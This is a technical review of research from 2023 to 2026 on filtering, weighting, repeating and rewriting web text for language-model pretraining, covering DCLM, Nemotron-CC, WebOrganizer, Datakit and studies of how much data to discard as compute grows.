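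Training data whose words better matched certain tests raised scores mainly on those tests. The comparison was within a single corpus, so differences in extraction and deduplication cannot explain the gains. But pages that use the words of science questions are usually about science, so the experiment cannot show whether vocabulary or knowledge caused the gains. The word-match measure also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

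Kim and colleagues also tried the filter on a 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 71.2% on MMLU after a first stage of training. A second stage of 2 trillion tokens raised the score to 75.6%. When the second stage instead used 200 billion tokens, with the web part filtered, the score rose to 74.3%. They did not run a second stage on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so how much of that gain came from the filter is unknown.

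*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, tested whether quality classifiers also favour copies of benchmarks. It mixed 35 benchmark samples into 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked them all with four classifiers. The classifiers that produce better models from the same amount of text generally ranked the benchmark samples higher. Copies are unlikely to explain the gains so far, since removing them did not lower DCLM's scores. The risk of contamination grows as more benchmark questions appear on the web, because a filter that discards 90% of ordinary pages may keep nearly all the pages that contain those questions.

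## 2024–2026: how much to discard as compute grows

Most tests of filters used training runs short enough that a strict filter left about as much text as the run needed. Longer runs have to repeat that text or include lower-quality pages. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so training on it alone would take more than five full passes.

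### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the value of repetition by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4. Some runs repeated their data 1,500 times. The team then changed the Chinchilla formula for loss. In place of the token count, they put the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect:

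D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. The table gives D′ for a corpus of one trillion tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
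| No limit | – | 16 |

A second epoch on the same data is worth 97% as much as an epoch of new data, and a sixteenth only 38%. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion. Benchmark scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs. The formula behind these percentages is too optimistic about extreme repetition because it cannot predict a loss that rises again, as it did in models trained for 44 epochs.

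By this formula, training on DCLM-Baseline for 20 trillion tokens would be worth about 18 trillion fresh tokens, so repetition would lose little. Training for 60 trillion tokens would be worth only 40 trillion fresh ones.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filters that left so little data that the model had to train on it more than once. They started with 178 billion tokens of C4, kept the quarter that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it almost twice. This raised the average score on 19 language tasks. Deduplication, which left 21 billion tokens to repeat four times, did not. Filtering helped more on a noisier corpus, and they advised developers who are short of data to filter only noisy text.

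Developers often repeat only the scarcest part of a mix, such as mathematics. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated a set of texts from one field between one and seven times and filled the rest of the run with fresh web text. Loss on new mathematical text was lowest at about five uses, and the best number was lower for code, medicine and Wikipedia. The best number hardly depended on the size of the repeated set. It rose slightly with model size when larger models also trained on proportionally more tokens, as they do in practice. When every model trained on the same number of tokens, larger models overfitted sooner. A number of repeats that is safe in a small proxy run should therefore be safe in a bigger run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

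Repeating only part of the training data can also harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies training runs where a tenth of the tokens come from a repeated subset, and treats the harm as wasted compute. Its largest model had only 344 million parameters.

### Cut-offs that loosen with compute

If good text loses value with repetition, a fresh mediocre page eventually becomes worth more than a good page the model has already learned from. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found this crossover for CLIP models, which match images with captions. They used a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs from DataComp, of which LAION's filter kept about a tenth. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, training on the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tests. After about 450 million,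 when the filtered run had used each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

To predict the best cut-off for any compute budget, Goyal and colleagues sorted the pairs by score and trained separate models on the top tenth, the next tenth, and so on. They estimated how useful each tenth was at first and how quickly its usefulness fell with repetition. The top tenth was much more useful at first, but after four epochs it was less useful than unseen data from the fourth tenth. They combined these estimates to predict results for mixtures of tenths without training models on the mixtures. The last column of the table follows from the size of the pool.

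| Training examples | Best share of the pool to keep | Epochs over that share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | 10% | up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | 20% | 4 to 14 |
| 350 to 640 million | 30% | 9 to 17 |

Actual training runs agreed at both ends of this range: keeping 10% was best at 32 million examples and 30% at 640 million.

The numbers may not apply to text. CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the crossing point might come much later with a bigger pool. CLIP runs also commonly last 30 or 40 epochs, while language models rarely train for more than a few.

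For language models, two groups disagree about whether the best cut-off loosens as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which introduced the BETR filter, estimates that the best share to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³, even without repetition. Very strict filters may remove kinds of text that a larger model could have learned from, which would fit the finding in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering can hurt. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the cut-off, model size and training length in a similar way and saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the disagreement comes from extrapolation. The BETR team based its curves on models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the 30% figure is well outside the range it measured.

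### Ten epochs of good text against one of average text

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari et al., 2025) compared the two options. The larger corpus was DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, which had been filtered by rules but not by a quality classifier. The smaller one was DCLM-Baseline, the top tenth of the larger. One model trained for one epoch on RefinedWeb, and another trained for ten epochs on a tenth as much text from DCLM-Baseline, so both trained on the same number of tokens.

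Repeating data did a lot of harm with the usual training settings. The team reduced the harm by raising weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters slightly towards zero at each step and so makes particular texts harder to memorise. The table gives CORE scores (the average of 22 rescaled benchmarks) for 12.6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, counting repeats.

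| Epochs | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs lowered performance by 6.1 points at the normal weight decay and by 2.7 points at the best one. With weight decay adjusted, training on ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat training on one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute budget the team tried, and the lead was larger on MMLU. So a strict filter can be worth using even when the model has to train on the filtered data ten times.

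However, repeated DCLM-Baseline could do worse than a single epoch of RefinedWeb when the number of unique tokens fell too far below the Chinchilla amount. Fang and colleagues also expect that if data became much scarcer than compute, a couple of epochs on RefinedWeb would beat many epochs on DCLM-Baseline, but they did not run that comparison.

They then asked whether to repeat some pages more than others. DCLM-Baseline already repeats pages by accident, because its makers removed duplicates only within separate portions of the corpus. The share of pages that were near-copies of others was 33% in a version built from a small part of the crawl and 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A single pass through the full corpus therefore uses many pages several times, and developers will run out of different good pages sooner than its size of 3.8 trillion tokens suggests.

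The number of copies of a document turned out to be a sign of its quality. Fang and colleagues selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Selection | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies, so repeats remain | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
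| One copy of each page that had at least seven copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of each of the best pages, by classifier score and copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Random sampling from the corpus beat sampling after deduplication because it favours pages with many copies but rarely picks the same page twice. Penedo and colleagues similarly found with FineWeb that removing copies across all snapshots left worse text.

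These tests had enough good pages to avoid repeats. To imitate a shortage, Fang and colleagues cut the corpus to 280 billion tokens, left its duplicates in, and again trained on 138 billion. Selecting pages by classifier score and using each about equally often (roughly three times) gave a CORE score of 40.4. Using the best pages up to five times and weaker ones fewer times gave 41.2. The 0.8-point gain is small enough to be chance, but a filter can set how many copies of each page to use, including zero.

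### A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) concluded in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a developer with unlimited compute should not filter its pretraining data at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that benefit from more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

They judged a dataset by the lowest loss that any model can reach on it:

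best loss of a dataset = the minimum, over all model sizes M and training lengths N, of the loss of a model with M parameters trained on N tokens.

N counts repeats, so each dataset can have as many epochs as it benefits from, unlike in a fixed-recipe test.

Nobody can run this search on the whole crawl, so the team drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool of 240 trillion. They filtered the samples and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. Because the samples are so small, a training run that is feasible today can stand in for a future run with far more compute relative to its data.

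The main comparison used the sample of 670 million tokens and five filters, all taken from the DCLM pipeline.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 |
| At least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% | 304 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb (all three, with similar rules) | 13% | 87 |
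| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and classifier) | 2.1% | 14 |

The measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (machine-written educational text). For the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample stayed behind every filter except DCLM-Baseline, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. For models of 330 million parameters and more, it overtook all five filters after enough training, and it did so earlier for larger models. Unfiltered text was the worst dataset at the smallest compute budgets and the best at the largest.

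Mohri and colleagues increased DCLM-Baseline from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had, because 14 million may be too few to train any language model. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still did better with a large enough model.

A more serious concern is that these models are weak. The best loss in the comparison was 3.37, a perplexity of about 29, whereas Penedo and colleagues' model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 12.7 on C4. The test texts and tokens differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show how little a model can learn from 670 million tokens. Models this weak may still lack basic facts about language, which even poor pages supply. Models trained on trillions of tokens might gain less from such pages.

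Moreover, filters usually improve benchmark scores rather than loss on these texts. Mohri and colleagues preferred loss because it fluctuates less. They also checked three easy benchmarks (PIQA, SocialIQA and ARC's easier questions) and found noisier but roughly similar trends. MMLU, where classifiers have given some of their largest gains, is too hard for models of this kind.

### Adding junk on purpose

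To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, the team added two kinds to the 670-million-token sample. One was strings of invented words, made by randomly combining 10,000 random sequences of three to eight letters. The other was real pages from outside the sample with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample.

Both shuffled pages and invented words hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters the gaps were smaller, and after about 11 billion tokens, training on most of the datasets with shuffled pages gave better results than training on the clean sample. The exception was the dataset with eight times as much shuffled text, where the loss was still falling when the run ended. A small amount of invented words also helped slightly, perhaps because it made memorisation harder.

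Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information. If a page once read "The capital of France is Paris", the shuffled version still has "France" and "Paris" near each other. The shuffled pages were also new, while the model had already used the clean sample many times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large models can benefit from very poor text when they have no better new text. The model trained on added shuffled text lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because it has no way yet to tell whether the page is shuffled.

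Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simplified linear model that has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap, such as predicting prose and predicting junk. The model's rank, a measure of its capacity, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the rank is high enough, the model learns every task as well as it could have learned each alone. Otherwise it fails to learn the weakest patterns, and patterns from junk can displace useful ones.

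A page that claims Copenhagen is the capital of France conflicts with the pages that name Paris, so a filter can help only if it keeps right pages at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the pages that name the capital are right. A filter that keeps half of the right pages and a tenth of the wrong ones raises that share to 98%. A filter that keeps 1% of the right pages and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it to 82%.

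The team searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.9 and 0. The search covered only a few subjects with rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics on which the web has many errors.

### Crossing points and the extrapolation to 10³⁰

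To see whether the result for 670 million tokens holds for larger pools, Mohri and colleagues measured the pool size at which unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb. For the one-billion-parameter model, the crossing points were roughly as follows.

| Pool (tokens) | Epochs until unfiltered text wins | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
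| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

When the pool grew by a factor of 15, the training needed to reach the crossing grew by a factor of about 150. If the model is too small, there is no crossing. An 80-million-parameter model had one with a pool of 670 million tokens but none with 10 billion. Larger models need fewer epochs, so reaching the crossing depends on whether model size keeps up with the pool.

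Mohri and colleagues fitted two curves to predict the compute at which unfiltered text would outperform filtered text for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the open model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four epochs. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for current frontier pretraining. They also cite a forecast that frontier pretraining will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

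Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so at 600 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 epochs over the whole pool. With four epochs, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The two assumptions give the same total compute for very different models, but this agreement offers limited reassurance. Both curves fit the measurements very closely, but they extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger.

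Mohri and colleagues list several limits of their work. They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many large models now use only some for each token. They did not test weighting pages, changing their order during training, or the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Small random samples contain few duplicates, but the whole crawl has many. Their pool also ends in 2022, before large amounts of AI-written text reached the web, and they do not know whether such text is harmful. They still expect filtering to matter wherever compute is the bottleneck.

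### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a filter can improve a score at one training budget. Acceleration means the model reaches the same final performance with less training data, and advancement means the filter raises the best performance the model can reach with any amount of data. The distinction applies to data curation, which here includes both choosing pages and choosing the proportions of different sources.

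Their central claim is that data selection can improve a model's final result only if the training data differs from the target, meaning the text or tasks on which the developer wants the model to do well. With unlimited training, a model minimises its average loss on the training distribution. If that distribution is the same as the target, the model already reaches the lowest target loss it can, though a good selection may get it there faster. If the two distributions differ, a selection that brings them closer can improve the final result, provided the pool contains the right material.

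To find out whether there is a gap before paying for curation, they propose a number, Δ, that needs only one training run on uncurated data. For a single pool and a single target, it is

Δ = |(target loss − training loss) of the model − (target loss − training loss) of a reference model|.

Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0 on its training text and 2.5 on the target. The difference of 0.5 could mean that the target is unlike the training text, or that the target is harder to predict. A reference model that never trained on this pool has losses of 2.3 and 2.7 on the same two texts, a difference of 0.4. Most of the first model's difference therefore comes from the target being harder to predict, and Δ is the remaining 0.1.

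Δ is never exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues compare it with values from runs where training and target text come from the same source. They treat the gap as real if Δ is more than three standard deviations above those values. In their tests, measuring Δ a tenth of the way through training was early enough. A low Δ does not rule out a gap, since different kinds of text can happen to give similar losses.

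They first tested this on mixtures of seven sources, including Wikipedia, code and scientific papers. They trained 160-million-parameter models and compared equal shares of each source with five methods that optimise the shares. The table gives perplexity on the target (lower is better).

| Situation | Δ | Equal shares | Optimised shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is the same seven sources | 0.076 | 19.7 | 19.7 to 20.2 |
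| Target is Common Crawl text, absent from training | 0.468 | 49.2 | 40.2 to 41.1 |
| Same seven sources, but only 300 million tokens | 0.649 | 28.6 | 26.0 to 28.2 |

The gains lasted when there was a gap. Without one, an optimised mixture led by 3.5 points of perplexity early on but lost that lead by the end. In the last row, the gap arose because small sources ran out early and the model overfitted to the repeated text. Repeating the tests with 1.1 billion parameters and one of the methods gave gains of 0.1, 5.3 and 2.3 points.

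The test of selection is closer to web filtering. The team continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on either 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages or a selected 60% of that text. When the target was more of the same web pages, training on everything gave an average score of 17.2% over eight mathematics benchmarks. The selection methods scored between 14.3% and 17.5%, and a random 60% scored 16.4%. The team then changed the target to worked problems, which are rare among the web pages. Two methods that use the target to choose text scored 27.1% and 31.3%, while three methods that do not gained nothing. As the team moved the target step by step from web pages to problems, both Δ and the gain of the best method rose.

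The experiments support the claim that a filter helps only if the data has something to correct. They are weaker evidence that the gains are permanent, because the team could only check that the lead was not shrinking up to a fixed training budget. The largest models had 1.1 billion parameters.

### How far the findings conflict

The case for no filter is consistent with the tests in which strict filters won. In Mohri and colleagues' own results, unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute. DCLM and similar contests fix a compute budget at which a model can use only a small part of the pool, and a developer in that position should be selective. Fang and colleagues' comparison is also compatible, because they trained for one epoch on RefinedWeb and ten on DCLM-Baseline, whereas Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset for as many epochs as were useful.

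The BETR tests suggest that the benefit narrows with training, though it was still substantial at the largest scale tested. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on either rule-filtered text or the selection aimed at the 39 varied benchmarks, and scored both on the ten standard ones. The selection led by 4.9 points after 140 billion tokens (60.9 against 56.0) and by 1.7 after 1.4 trillion (65.0 against 63.3). The lead may have shrunk partly because points are harder to gain at higher scores. On MMLU alone, the selection still led by 8.5 points after 1.4 trillion tokens.

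A frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 41 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla rule. Applying RefinedWeb's rules to DCLM's pool would leave about 31 trillion tokens, so the run would take about 1.3 epochs, compared with about 11 on DCLM-Baseline. At that scale, using a classifier to keep 30% or 50% of the rule-filtered text is a serious alternative to keeping 10%, but dropping all filters is not. No public experiment has tested these cut-offs with that much compute.

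The lowest loss achievable with unlimited compute may also be out of reach in practice. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years to get close to its best stopping point. The study finds that repeated data calls for smaller batches, which leave less work to divide among processors, so adding more processors speeds up training only up to a point.

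Mohri and colleagues' findings are in tension with Wang and colleagues'. Raw Common Crawl is very different from FineWeb-Edu or Cosmopedia, so by Wang and colleagues' account a filter had a gap to correct, yet the filters lost. A gap makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a filter that closes the gap also discards text. Model size probably also matters. In the simplified model behind Wang and colleagues' theory, one small set of parameters has to serve every source, so the proportions of the sources determine the compromise. A model large enough to learn each kind of page separately has to compromise less, and unsuitable pages then mainly waste compute.

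If that explanation is right, quality classifiers, like rules, should eventually do worse than no filter. The evidence is thinner for classifiers than for rules, because Mohri and colleagues used only RefinedWeb's rules when they enlarged the pool. They tested DCLM's classifier only on the 670-million-token sample, where the models were too weak for the knowledge exams on which the classifier helps most.

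## 2024–2026: weighting and rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A filter with a single cut-off discards pages just below it along with the spam, and gives pages just above it the same weight as the best in the crawl. This does little harm in a short run that needs only a small share of the pool, but a long run can need more text than a strict filter leaves. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, or about 1 trillion after near-duplicates are removed. From late 2024, several corpus builders kept most of the usable text and set how often a model would train on each kind of page. Some also used language models to rewrite pages that a filter would have dropped.

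### Nemotron-CC: three classifiers and five bands

Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted more good text from the same crawl, so in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) they first looked for losses before the classifier stage. They counted the tokens in 13 Common Crawl snapshots that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 3 or higher. Text extracted with trafilatura contained 80 billion such tokens after the usual rule-based filtering. Text extracted with jusText contained 104 billion with the filtering and 127 billion without it, so the rules had removed 18% of the highly rated tokens.

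Su and colleagues therefore applied rules only to pages with low classifier scores. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, this raised MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5%, while the average of the other benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. Dropping the rules for every page gave an MMLU score of 55.5%.

Classifiers also miss pages that other classifiers like. In one snapshot, Su and colleagues collected the pages that either FineWeb-Edu's classifier or DCLM's rated as high quality. The two agreed on only 10% of them. Su and colleagues then combined three classifiers: DCLM's fastText model and NVIDIA's two versions of FineWeb-Edu's, which learned from Mixtral and Nemotron ratings. The combination works in four steps:

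1. Rank all pages by each classifier's score and cut each ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 (worst) to 19 (best).
2. Give each page the highest of its three numbers. A page with 6, 9 and 19 goes into bucket 19.
3. Test each bucket by training. Take an 8-billion-parameter model that is 70% of the way through pretraining and continue for 50 billion tokens, with 34% of them from the bucket and the rest from the usual mix.
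4. Group the buckets into five bands by the model's average score on nine tasks.

Bucket 19 would hold 5% of the pages if the three classifiers always agreed, and 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, if their scores were unrelated. It holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers mostly give their top scores to different pages, though the comparison is rough because pages differ in length.

| Band | Buckets | Share of tokens |
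|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 9.2% |

Nearly half the text falls into one band of six buckets, within which a higher classifier score made little difference to the trained model.

In a separate comparison, the three classifiers together labelled 25% of the tokens as high quality, and DCLM's alone labelled 11%. Over ten benchmarks, the model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4, and the model trained on DCLM's selection averaged 58.4. That lead comes entirely from Social IQa, on which the DCLM model scored 33.9%, about what guessing gives. On the other nine benchmarks, the DCLM model was slightly ahead. The combination therefore found more than twice as much text of about the same quality.

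The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion are rewritten. To compare it with other corpora, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus under test.

| Corpus | Original text without near-copies (trillion tokens) | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
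| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 0.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full corpus performed as well as DCLM-Baseline and has over four times as much distinct text. Its best part, which also includes 0.5 trillion rewritten tokens, did better in a run of this length. Su and colleagues also trained a model for 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained for the same number of tokens. The two models' averages over ten benchmarks were only half a point apart, and the rest of their training data also differed.

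### Choosing the mix of subjects and formats

Nemotron-CC's bands rank pages by quality whatever their subject. Wettig and colleagues, whose 24 subjects and 24 formats helped to explain what classifiers select, also used these categories to design a better mix. Their tool, WebOrganizer, treats the mix as a quantity to optimise by experiment:

1. Train 512 models of 50 million parameters on different mixes of subjects, for 1 billion tokens each.
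2. Measure each model's loss on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this loss from the mix.
4. Search for the mix with the lowest predicted loss, without raising any subject above 6.5 times its natural share.

The limit in step 4 ensures that no subject runs out of pages. Wettig and colleagues repeated the process for formats, then multiplied the subject and format proportions. If the best mixes had 20% science and 10% tutorials, science tutorials would supply 2% of the text. Training the 512 small models took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly as many as one of the 1-billion-parameter runs they were meant to improve.

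A quality classifier can then choose pages within each category until the category reaches its share. The cut-off becomes stricter for subjects that the mix reduces and looser for those it increases. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks for 1-billion-parameter models.

| Choice of pages | Natural mix | Optimised mix |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 56.2 |
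| DCLM's classifier | 55.1 | 56.1 |

An optimised mix of random pages did slightly better than FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and combining the two did better still. The combination raised FineWeb-Edu's HellaSwag score from 56.0% to 62.5% but left its MMLU score unchanged. The mix thus restored the everyday material that the classifier had thinned out. The mix was optimised for MMLU and HellaSwag, but scores on other benchmarks, such as PIQA and the easier ARC questions, also improved.

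The Allen Institute for AI used these categories at full scale in Dolma 3, the corpus of its OLMo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's researchers sorted deduplicated web text into WebOrganizer's 24 subjects with a fastText model trained to imitate the original classifier, which was too slow for so much text. A second fastText model gave each page a quality score. The researchers then divided the pages within each subject into 20 equal tiers by score, producing 480 groups that total 8 trillion tokens. To make the training mix, they filtered this pool for quality and changed the proportions of the subjects.

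Ranking pages within subjects prevents a classifier from setting the subject mix by accident. If the best film reviews score 0.3 and average chemistry pages score 0.5, a single cut-off at 0.4 would remove every film review. With tiers, the best 5% of film reviews rank the same as the best 5% of chemistry pages, and the developer decides separately how much of each subject to use.

### Datakit: learning a weight for every bucket

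Marin, the open project that had compared fastText with BERT, combined the sorting and the regression in a pipeline called Datakit, which starts from existing open datasets instead of a fresh crawl. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a mixture of 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from a few organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and an EU language-technology project. Many small sources supply books, mathematics problems and illustrations stored as code.

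Many of these datasets derive from the same crawls, so Datakit deduplicated them together, removing 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total. It then dropped every document that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. This step matters for borrowed data because, as Held warns, a dataset's "train" split may contain another benchmark's test questions.

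Datakit sorts the remaining 23 trillion tokens into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. It assigns each document a topic based on its embedding and a band based on a quality scorer. Marin sets the limits of the bands separately for prose, code and mathematics, because a scorer that rates essays higher than code could otherwise put nearly all program files in the bottom band.

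No bucket has to be excluded in advance. Held argues that some documents are worth repeating many times, and that weaker ones remain useful because a model will encounter messy text in use. To find how often to sample from each bucket, the team did just over 1,000 proxy runs with different weights and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights.

An invented example with two buckets shows how this works. Bucket A holds 1 trillion tokens of highly rated science pages, and bucket B holds 9 trillion tokens of middling pages about everyday life. Let a be the share of training tokens that come from A. Three proxy runs give these average scores:

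| Share from A | Share from B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 42.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 47.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 45.4 |

The simplest curve with a peak that passes through all three points is

score = 40 + 24a − 20a².

The predicted score peaks at 47.2 when a = 24/40, or 60%, although no proxy run used that mix. Training without a filter is the special case of weighting where a stays at its natural share of 10%, and its predicted score is 42.2. Keeping only A is the special case where a = 100%, and its predicted score is 44.0.

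In a full run of 10 trillion tokens, the model would train on 6 trillion tokens from A, or six passes through that bucket, and 4 trillion from B, or less than half of that bucket. A page in A would therefore appear about 13.5 times as often as a page in B.

The short proxy runs never had to repeat A, so their results don't reflect how much less a model learns from the sixth pass than from the first. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the sixth pass is worth about 74% of a pass through fresh text, so the best share of A for the full run is probably somewhat below 60%. Using 60% anyway would matter little in this example, since the curve gives 47.0 at both 50% and 70%.

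With 200 buckets, a formula of the same kind with a term for every pair would have about 20,000 coefficients, twenty times the number of proxy runs. Any usable regression therefore has to assume that most buckets do not interact much. The approach also relies on proxy runs, which can be wrong. In Magnusson and colleagues' tests, they picked the worse of two corpora about one time in five.

### Rewriting pages

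Weighting leaves pages unchanged, but even a poor page may contain useful information that a language model could rewrite clearly. For example, it could turn the invented shop page "SALE!! kettles from £19!! limescale? vinegar + water 1:1, leave 1hr, rinse x2, CLICK HERE" into "To remove limescale from a kettle, fill it with equal parts of vinegar and water, leave it for an hour and rinse it twice."

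*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for web corpora. According to Su and colleagues, it found that small models, of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, were good enough to rephrase pages, and that training on the results lowered perplexity and raised benchmark scores. A small model suffices because it only has to restate a text in another style, whereas writing a textbook from nothing, as GPT-3.5 did for phi-1, requires a model that knows the subject.

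Nemotron-CC used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite both low-quality and high-quality text. The model turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia. It also produced 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion tokens of the best text, using five prompts that asked for a Wikipedia-style version, questions with answers, a condensed passage, the knowledge without the filler, or a list of facts. Su and colleagues split pages into short segments before rewriting them because the model oversimplified longer inputs.

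Separate experiments tested rewriting on low-quality and high-quality pages, using 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. For high-quality pages, replacing four of the eight passes through the original text with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Rewriting is therefore also a way to reuse good pages without repeating them word for word.

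### Recycling what the filter drops

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) focused on the 90% of pages that DCLM's classifier rejects. They started from text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. They used Llama 3.3 70B to identify each page's purpose and what a good version would need, and then to write that version.

Rewritten pages can still be useless, so they went through a second filter, a fastText classifier. It used DCLM's reference set, but its negative examples were random rewritten pages instead of random web pages. A classifier trained with ordinary web pages as negatives might have passed almost anything in a fluent machine style, a weakness that the Wikipedia-style experiments exposed in other filters. Nguyen and colleagues kept the top 10% of the rewritten pages and mixed them with the top 10% of the originals.

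They compared this mix with original text alone under DCLM's recipe. The table gives results for models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of original pages | 34.5 billion | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| Best 10% of originals from a pool twice as large | 69 billion | 42.5 | 35.6 |
| Best 10% of originals and best 10% of rewritten pages | 69 billion | 44.5 | 44.7 |

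Adding rewritten pages helped more than adding the same amount of original text from a larger crawl. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the filter would have dropped. The gain was smaller for smaller models, at 1.0 point on CORE for 1 billion parameters and 1.3 points for 3 billion. Nguyen and colleagues got the 1.3-point gain with a mix of 60% original text, while an even split of original and rewritten text gained only 0.2 points. Training on rewritten pages alone scored 1.9 points lower than training on originals at 1 billion parameters and 4.5 points lower at 3 billion.

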